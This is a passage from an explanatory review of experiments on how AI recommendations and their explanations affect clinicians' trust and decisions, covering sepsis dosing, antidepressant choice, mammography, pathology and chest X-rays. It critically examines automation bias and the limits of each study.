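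The comments do not prove the hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary how well the explanations matched clinicians' reasoning. Clinicians may also have struggled with the heatmaps because they were new, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the extra mental effort may have lowered trust or accuracy. The clinicians also did not share a single method that the model could have matched. When asked which image features they had used, they gave a wide variety of answers.

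Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, did vary the match. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students chest X-rays with explanations from imaginary models that distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung. Each explanation consisted of a heatmap, which the researchers had drawn, and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully the explanation reflected the model's behaviour. The heatmap marked either the medically relevant area or an irrelevant one, and the score was very high or very low. The researchers told participants that every model was 97 per cent accurate, then asked them to rate each one from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

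Doctors rated a model 1.81 points higher when a faithful heatmap marked the relevant area than when it marked an irrelevant one. For unfaithful heatmaps, the difference was 1.11 points. Faithfulness made less difference, adding 0.82 points when the heatmap marked the relevant area and 0.11 points when it marked an irrelevant one. The 0.82-point difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.0026).

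Students showed the same preference once Han and colleagues had taught them to tell male from female monarch butterflies. They favoured models whose heatmaps marked the features they had learned, so the preference seems to come from knowing what to look for rather than from medical training in particular.

A network might detect a collapsed lung by responding to the tube that doctors have already inserted to treat it. If an unfaithful heatmap covers the lung, a doctor will recognise her own reasoning in it and may recommend the network. Han and colleagues regard this as a bias, because users should establish that an explanation reflects the model before they interpret it. But the doctors had some reason for their approach, since they could check the anatomy themselves but had to take the unfamiliar faithfulness score on trust. The study used invented explanations with extreme scores and asked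 doctors about recommending models, so it did not measure whether they would follow one when treating a patient.

If the hypothesis is right, the sonographers made the opposite mistake. They disregarded comparisons that were actually part of the model's calculation, and the model was more accurate than they were.

Other work also links trust to familiar reasoning. Trust rose in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, where the developers had designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's. Participants in that experiment, too, saw the explanations last, so practice could account for part of the rise. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a model that suggests which of four conditions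 to treat. The psychologists found the model easier to trust because it listed the evidence for and against each suggestion, much as they would, and presented scores in a familiar clinical format. They trusted it only for low-risk uses, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing evidence of its performance. The study did not compare the model with a version without explanations.

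Designers who want to match clinicians' reasoning may misjudge what clinicians find convincing. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) trained a neural network to predict whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. Fourteen doctors saw different combinations of information about the network and rated their confidence in it, while 30 machine-learning experts predicted how the average doctor would respond.

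The experts expected doctors to be most confident when shown the data, the accuracy figures and two kinds of simplified model, without details of the training method. Doctors were more confident with four other combinations. They rated linear approximations, which are small readable models similar to those LIME produces, as the least useful item, and rated the training method almost as highly as details of the data. They were also less confident with the combination containing the most information than with some shorter ones.

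For individual patients, doctors gained a lot of confidence from changing a patient's characteristics and watching the predicted risk change. Learning whether the patient had survived added little, although the experts had expected the reverse. One outcome is weak evidence about a model, but unlike changing the inputs, it shows whether a prediction came true. All these differences are tentative, with 14 doctors and so many combinations, and Lahav and colleagues say they need more participants for statistically significant results.

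An accurate model may also lose clinicians' trust because its explanation reveals an odd but genuine clue. In *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the professor of medicine Nigam Shah discusses a model that predicted deaths in hospital. A visit from a priest was one of the strongest signs that a patient would soon die. The priest comes because someone already expects the death, so the visit predicts it without causing it. Clinicians who want to know why the patient is dying might therefore dismiss the model, even though its predictions are accurate. Shah thinks that would be a mistake if they are using the model to decide when to call the family, because that requires only a reliable warning.

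For other purposes, the clinicians' doubts would be justified. If a hospital wanted to find patients whom treatment could still save, a prediction that depends on a priest's visit would usually come too late. It might also fail in a hospital where priests visit everyone. Clinicians could anticipate both problems from the explanation, but not from the model's accuracy at the first hospital. Shah uses the case as an illustration and offers no measurements of how clinicians responded to the model.

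He also separates explanations of how a model calculates from explanations of what causes the outcome, and warns that giving people the wrong kind can make them distrust an accurate model. The sonographers received explanations of the calculation. Some of their comments suggest they were looking for anatomical reasons, such as a structure whose size or shape changes with age.

### Studies in which explanations raised trust

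Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies, found in a March 2023 search, that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, two found that they could increase or decrease it, and three found no clear effect. Explanations were more likely to raise trust when they were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice, while complex or contradictory ones could undermine it. This agrees with the sonographers' complaints, but their experience was not universal.

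In one of the positive studies, pathologists saw which areas of an image had led to a confident or an uncertain prediction. About 70 per cent said the explanations increased their trust, and roughly 10 per cent disagreed. The largest positive study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more willing to trust and use a model if they perceived its results as explainable. The survey linked two opinions, however, and physicians who already like AI may rate it highly on both. A study in intensive care reported increased trust but did not clearly state how many clinicians took part.

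In another of the reviewed studies, however, 41 practitioners who considered advice on chemotherapy found explanations based on similar examples easier to understand than some other kinds. A prescriber can probably judge whether two patients have similar histories more easily than a sonographer can judge whether two patches of skull are alike.

All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and most measured trust with questionnaires or interviews. They are still evidence against the general claim that explanations fail to raise trust, and Nicolson and colleagues' study, with ten participants, is too small to outweigh them. However, few of the reviewed studies reported how accurate the model was, so readers often cannot tell whether clinicians were right to trust it more. Readers can tell for the fetal model, since a sonographer who trusted it more and so followed it more often would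 usually have made better estimates.

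## Doctors choosing drugs with explained advice

Nicolson and colleagues knew the true age of every fetus, so they could tell when a sonographer was right to follow the model. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluid through a drip and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, so researchers can't check a doctor's choice against a correct answer. They can still measure how much advice changes the dose a doctor chooses and whether an explanation changes it further.

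The experiments below used earlier kinds of system, which showed doctors a fixed recommendation, sometimes with fixed reasons, and could not answer questions. Unlike most drug-interaction alerts, these systems proposed a treatment.

### Setting doses for patients with sepsis

For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recruited 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor worked through 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four as practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

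The advice came from AI Clinician, a system from 2018 that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. It sorts patients into 750 groups according to more than 40 measurements and recommends doses for each group. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

- the patient's data alone
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same group
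- the data and AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation

The explanation listed the five measurements on which the new patient came closest to his group's averages. If his heart rate and blood pressure nearly matched those averages but his age did not, the list might include the first two and leave out his age. A doctor could learn from this why the program had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should receive that dose.

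Nagendran and colleagues compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient. Compared with seeing only the data, seeing the recommendation without an explanation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. All four shifts were statistically significant, so the advice influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no measurable further effect. Information about other doctors' doses produced shifts of 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms, neither significant.

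The doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, with trainees averaging 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97 on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with how close the doctors' doses came to the explained recommendations. The doctors' general attitudes to AI also did not correlate with how closely they followed its advice.

Closeness to the recommended dose is an imperfect measure of influence because each doctor saw each patient only once, so a doctor who would have chosen that dose anyway looks the same as one who changed her mind. Sonographers who gave higher ratings of helpfulness did tend to improve more, which Nicolson and colleagues contrast with Nagendran's result. They could detect such a link better because they compared each person's estimates before and after the explanations, but their study was small and measured accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues measured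 closeness to the advice.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Nobody could say for certain which of AI Clinician's doses were wrong. For a later experiment, the same research group wrote the recommendations itself and made some dangerous. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a large screen, and could then change their prescriptions.

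Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One patient, for example, had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves, and the unsafe advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically. Four explanations appeared with every recommendation:

- how much better the program rated its dose than the alternatives
- the change it predicted in the patient's risk of dying soon
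- the five measurements that had counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced it during training

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 per cent if it includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A nurse then followed a script to argue for one unsafe recommendation, and two junior physicians who had wanted to stop it changed their minds.

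The average vasopressor dose still changed more after unsafe advice (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than after safe advice (0.01). Unsafe recommendations were often much further from what the physicians had chosen, so moving even a small fraction of the way towards them could change the dose a lot. The weight of advice, which accounts for that distance, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician may therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still adjust her own prescription towards it. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would probably have caught the error on a real ward.

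Every physician saw explanations with every recommendation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they would have stopped fewer unsafe doses without them.

### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) judged the choices against expert opinion rather than patients' recovery. Five psychopharmacologists, specialists in drugs for mental illness, rated 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients. A drug scored 1 if the experts' most common rating put it among the best choices, 0.5 if that rating was fair, and 0 if it put the drug among the worst.

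In August 2019, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants in 17 online cases. Five cases came without advice, eight came with a recommendation for a drug that experts rated best, and four came with a recommendation for a drug they rated worst. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which guidelines treat as less suitable for such patients. Jacobs and colleagues invented all the recommendations but labelled each as the work of a different machine-learning model, so that clinicians would not form a view of any one model's accuracy.

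Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, an almost uninformative statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The rest gave rules of thumb from two expert psychopharmacologists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

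Without any recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their average scores with each kind of advice.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians would have scored 0.667 by always accepting the recommendation. They scored 0.356 with advice, the same as without it. Correct recommendations raised their average only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. Incorrect recommendations lowered it to 0.299, a small but statistically significant effect (0.16 standard deviations, p = 0.0018).

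Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when they received a wrong recommendation with a list of features. This was significantly below their score without advice (p = 0.004, 0.28 standard deviations), and Nicolson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations can make clinicians' decisions worse. But that comparison combines the effects of the wrong recommendation and the explanation. The effect of the explanation alone is the difference between 0.262 and the 0.298 that clinicians scored with wrong, unexplained advice. Jacobs and colleagues do not report that difference as significant, and the two 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345) overlap widely. The study shows that wrong advice did harm and that no explanation reliably prevented it, but it leaves open whether the list of features added to the harm.

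The clinicians seem to have noticed little of this. They were about as confident in their choices with wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as with no advice (3.67). They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones, but the kind of explanation made no significant difference to these ratings. Among the wrong recommendations, those with a list of features had the highest average helpfulness rating (3.48), although clinicians made their worst choices after seeing them.

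Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful (r = 0.32). Some participants may simply have clicked through the questions, since Jacobs and colleagues recruited online over two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Picking one of the 24 drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4 per cent of the time, close to the 5 per cent observed.

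### Whether the doctors used the reasons

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, describe how an explanation is supposed to protect a patient. The doctor sees an unsafe recommendation, reads the reasons for it, and rejects the advice because she notices a flaw in them or finds nothing that would justify such a dose. This could fail if the explanations are poor or the doctor never looks at them. She may also judge the dose directly, without needing the reasons.

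The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses on the simulated ward, and the glasses produced usable recordings for 19 of the 38. These 19 looked at each of the four explanations between 3.3 and 6.1 times as often as they would have by chance, given how much of their view it occupied. They may not have read closely, however. They blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI display as when looking at the patient, monitor or chart, and people usually blink less when they concentrate.

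The physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which was not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself, which may overstate its share. If 94 and 75 are averages for a single explanation, as their wording suggests, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 30 per cent, though most would still have gone to the recommendation.

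The physicians also did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more often after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen doses, so they could see immediately that the machine's doses were very different. The eye-tracking data suggest that they judged the recommendation rather than the reasons given for it.

The support for this is modest. Nineteen physicians were too few to detect a moderate difference in attention to the explanations. The researchers also kept the explanations for each patient the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, to avoid adding more conditions. A physician who read them carefully would not have found weaker reasons for a dangerous dose, though she might have noticed that the reasons did not fit the dose. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme. An experienced physician can reject a massive overdose without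 reading an explanation, but she might need one to judge a dose that is only slightly too high.

Poor explanations could still account for the first experiment's result, where nobody recorded what the doctors looked at. Several of those doctors said the five measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* also wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking, and a senior doctor in neonatal care preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Nagendran and colleagues see the same dilemma for designers as in the case of the priest's visit, because such a system is valuable partly for finding patterns that doctors miss.

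Familiar reasons are not enough either. The rules of thumb in the antidepressant study came from experts in the field, but clinicians did not choose significantly better with them than with no explanation. The placebo explanation had no clear effect, so there is also little sign that clinicians followed advice more readily just because it was explained. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with people who were not clinicians, in which advice seemed to have more influence when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor.

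He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tried to make explanations agree with medical knowledge. Their neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a post-hoc method estimates how much each factor and each pair of factors contributed to the dose. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the developers added constraints until the specialists agreed that the explanations made medical sense. Junior clinicians set insulin doses more accurately with this system. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, although they too reported more confidence.

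The gain for junior clinicians suggests that explained advice can help people with less experience. But He and colleagues constrained the explanations and left the network that calculates the doses unchanged. If the network relied on a medically odd pattern, the constraints could hide it from the doctor, much like the unfaithful heatmaps in Han and colleagues' experiment.

### What surveys can show about explanations

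*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey that seems to contradict these experiments. Of the 57 respondents, who mostly worked in emergency and intensive care at one American health system, 79 per cent agreed that understanding AI's outputs increases trust, and all rated transparency as important or very important. In Nagendran's first experiment, however, doctors changed their doses just as much without an explanation as with one.

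Both results can be true, because the survey was about trust and the experiment measured reliance. The survey statement is also about understanding, which an explanation may not provide. An intensive-care doctor could sincerely agree with the statement and still learn nothing useful from an explanation that lists five measurements.

The survey also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether explanations change doctors' decisions. A doctor who follows an explained recommendation cannot know what she would have done with the same recommendation and no explanation, so her opinion about the effect is partly a guess. Most of the staff surveyed had even less basis for an opinion, since 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice. The researchers recruited through staff email lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth and could not calculate a response rate, so they may have reached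 mainly people with strong views about AI.

Ratings that doctors give immediately after using a tool have a firmer basis, but they did not predict behaviour in either of the Nagendran experiments. On the simulated ward, physicians rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, far more favourably than the doctors in the first experiment. Their ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4, yet looked at them the most relative to the space each explanation took up. Some of that may have been reading time, because the past cases contained more text.

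We cannot conclude that clinicians' reports about explanations are always unreliable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of these 57, 41 used clinicians' own reports, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the tool, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the tool's accuracy; some used more than one method. Strong and colleagues conclude that this evidence cannot establish how far stated trust differs from reliance, or in which direction, and recommend collecting all three measures in the same study.

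## Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists how accurate they thought an AI program was and recorded how they rated mammograms with its suggestions. The researchers had planted the wrong suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones they were.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists sum up what they see with a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS:

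- 1: nothing abnormal
- 2: a harmless finding, such as a simple cyst
- 3: a finding that is probably harmless, which usually calls for another scan within months
- 4: a suspicious finding, which usually calls for a biopsy
- 5: a finding that is very likely to be cancer

The BI-RADS category a radiologist assigns largely determines the patient's next step, though it is not a diagnosis. If the radiologist gives a cyst a 4 instead of a 2, a healthy woman may have a biopsy. If the radiologist gives a cancer a 2, the patient goes home until her next routine screening.

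The radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested category for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no working program produced them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The screen could also display a heatmap, as the captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show, so the readers had some indication of where the program had supposedly found something, but not of why it was assigned category 4 rather than 3.

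The table shows how often the readers chose the correct category. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
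| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, describe these rates as falling from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The numbers match the original, but "falling" is misleading because the two columns describe different mammograms. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder, the readers would have done worse on them anyway. That seems unlikely to explain all of a 60-percentage-point gap, but it could explain part of it. The very experienced readers may also have done better on those 12 partly because they read mammograms better, with or without advice.

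Some of the mistakes would have made no difference to a patient. Dratsch and colleagues required the exact category, so answering 1 instead of 2 counted as an error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later experiment with trainee radiologists, groups 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 because the categories in each pair have similar consequences for care.

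Inexperienced readers relied too much on the program when it was wrong, but they also chose a wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where it suggested the right one. Over the set of 40 mammograms, some of which came with wrong suggestions, their rates work out at about 62 per cent correct. They would have scored 70 per cent by accepting every suggestion.

### Trust or deference to the researchers

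Inexperienced radiologists gave the program's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. A radiologist who believes this has good reason to defer to the program, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged the belief. On this interpretation, the radiologists relied on the program because they mistakenly trusted it.

The radiologists may also have been deferring to the people running the study. A radiologist could reasonably assume that researchers would not give her a program that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. She might also accept a doubtful category because no patient would be harmed, or because she thought the researchers wanted to see the program used. These explanations would all produce the same ratings, so researchers would need to vary who vouched for the program or the consequences of a mistake to tell them apart.

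The size of the effect also depends on the setting. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the study measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a program in clinical use. A radiologist who got wrong suggestions on nearly a third of mammograms at work would probably stop trusting the program.

### How readers come to accept wrong advice

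Psychologists divide the errors in automation bias into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person accepts wrong output, such as a rating of 4 for a harmless cyst. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the tool did not flag it. With the planted suggestions, a single mistake could be both kinds. A reader who rated a cancer 2 because the screen showed a 2 accepted wrong output and also missed a cancer that the program had not flagged.

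Many commercial programs mark suspicious areas and leave the rest of the image unmarked, which makes omissions easier to identify. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge the same 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images 0.47 times a second without the program and 0.44 times with it.

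The program also marked something in 14 healthy women, but the share of these women whom the readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent when they used it. This is the opposite of an error of commission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious on their own. The program marked three areas on it but gave them suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, and only two readers then marked it. The low scores may have reassured them. But everyone used the program in the second round, so the readers may instead have become less inclined to call women back in general, which would have made them both miss more cancers and clear more healthy women.

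A suggestion could affect a reader's judgment through anchoring. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even when it is irrelevant. A radiologist who sees a 4 on the screen may start by asking whether 4 is right, then look for features that support it. She might give weight to a few faint specks that she would have dismissed without the suggestion.

Radiologists can also change their minds after advice because they take a careful second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they changed their ratings after seeing a program's output. Some said it had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the program.

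A radiologist can check the program's suggestion only by reading the mammogram herself, which is the work the program was supposed to help with. If the program is right 95 times in 100, a competent reader who checks every suggestion will do about 95 checks that change nothing, so she might start to check less thoroughly. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did read faster as the experiment went on, although practice could explain that.

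### The same wrong advice from a person

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians treat advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as an AI system's output in half of the experiment and as an experienced radiologist's opinion in the other half.

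Six pieces of advice were right and two were wrong, and the wrong advice was assigned to patients at random. The same X-ray therefore appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so harder images cannot explain the results, though they might in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

Radiologists were 40 per cent more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38 per cent more accurate. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent misdiagnosed both patients for whom the advice was wrong, and another 28 per cent diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent misdiagnosed both and 17 per cent diagnosed both correctly. Each physician saw only two such patients, though, and some would have missed both diagnoses without any advice.

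Part of what looks like automation bias is therefore probably a response to advice in general. A junior doctor who reads "collapsed lung" in a senior colleague's note may anchor on it just as she would on a program's output. But Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while a program may display its answer first. A colleague can also explain how sure she is.

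The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but followed it just as much. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in the radiologists' ratings may have been too small to affect diagnoses, or that the radiologists may have given answers they thought would look good. Participants were less confident when they had relied on wrong advice, so some seem to have had doubts that they did not act on.

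No group worked without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm. It also does not prove that the source of advice never matters. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either a person or a program had already read, and they were more willing to overrule the program than a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the final decision would be correct were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the program.

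### Time pressure and experience

Wards and laboratories are busier than most experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) put time pressure on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI program that was very accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

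A common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value. For example, if the true value was 20 per cent and a pathologist raised her estimate from 22 to 28 because the program showed 35, she had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7 per cent). In another 29, pathologists corrected a wrong answer because of the program. The 7 per cent is a share of all estimates, including those where the program was right, so it can't be compared with the error rates for wrong suggestions on mammograms. The program may also not have caused all 38 changes. Pathologists find this estimate hard to make consistently, and no group did the task twice without AI to show how often people cross the 25 per cent line anyway.

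Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition, but those made under time pressure were further from the truth, off by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19. The pathologists also moved closer to the program's answer when they had only ten seconds. Their average weight of advice, limited to the range 0 to 1, was 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017).

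The program still made the pathologists more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Moving about halfway towards a second opinion is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either. But Rosbach and colleagues saw it as a problem that the pathologists also moved towards the program's predictions when these were poor, though not as far.

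More experienced pathologists relied on the program less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by 0.18 from the lowest band (less than five years) to the highest (more than 15). Only two participants were in the lowest band. Pathologists who were more confident in an answer they gave with the program's help tended to have relied on it more, so their confidence did not show that they had checked it.

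A program's false marks did not sway very experienced readers in one small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without the program. When it marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

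Skill does not always protect readers from wrong suggestions. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older generation of mammography software. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. Strong readers have less to gain from a program's help and more correct judgments to lose. The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study lost many correct judgments.

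### Recording a reading before seeing the advice

If the trouble comes from seeing the program's answer first, the obvious remedy is for the radiologist to read the image and record a category before opening the program's output. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as the easiest protection against anchoring, and he has also led an experiment that tested it.

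In the experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with a program's suggestions, and with both suggestions and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the suggestions by one category. The radiologists saw the suggestion before giving their own reading for some of these mammograms and afterwards for others.

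Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 per cent) when they saw it first. When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a correct category to the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 per cent). Even if all 360 readings were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points worse to 12 points better for giving their own reading first.

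The comparison may even overstate the benefit of recording a reading before seeing the suggestion. A radiologist who would have chosen the wrong category anyway counts as misled if she saw the suggestion first, but not if she had already recorded that category, because she then had no correct answer to abandon. Six readers are too few to rule out a useful benefit, but the result gives little support to the idea that recording a reading first protects against a wrong suggestion by itself.

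Physicians on the simulated intensive-care ward also chose their doses before they saw the advice. They would have stopped most of the extreme recommendations, but still adjusted their own prescriptions after seeing them. Committing to an answer first may help clinicians notice a large error, but help less when a suggestion is off by only one category.

The time added by recording a category depends on whether the radiologist would have read the whole image anyway. If so, it adds a few seconds, plus the time to compare the category with the program's output. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case in which the program marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas. An extra nine seconds on each of 100 mammograms would add 15 minutes to a session. This is a rough guide, because the cases with more marks may have been harder to read. Recording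 a category would add much more time at a hospital that bought the program to shorten reading, because radiologists would again have to read every image in full.

A clinician who has already committed to a judgment may also reject good advice. In the Stockholm trial ScreenTrustCAD, which covered about 55,000 women, a program read mammograms independently alongside two radiologists. The trade publication DOTmed reports that clinicians called back 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by the program and 14.2 per cent of those flagged by only one radiologist, although the program identified cancer at a higher rate. Many of the women flagged only by the program were presumably healthy, so the low callback rate was not entirely harmful. The trial also did not compare different orders of reading. But it shows that radiologists can easily set aside a program's finding when they read the mammogram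 differently.

Gaube and colleagues propose that the program give advice only when a physician asks for it. They did not test this, and they note that people who can choose whether to take advice often give it too little weight. A physician who is sure of a wrong answer would also have no reason to ask.

Even if recording a radiologist's reading before she sees the program's suggestion prevents few errors, it lets a hospital find them. Pesapane advises radiologists to write a one-line note whenever they reject the program's suggestion or change their own reading because of it, so that after a year the department knows where the program fails on the department's patients. A radiologist who always sees the suggestion first cannot keep this record, because she does not know what she would have decided without the suggestion.

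## The same biased advice with and without an explanation

An explanation might help clinicians quickly catch a model's mistakes by showing that it relied on something irrelevant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested this idea in a randomised vignette study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models and showed half of the clinicians heatmaps that exposed the bias.

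### Age, weight and a filter as false clues

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The Hospitalist reports that the study ran in 13 states and that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps and 231 to see the model's scores alone.

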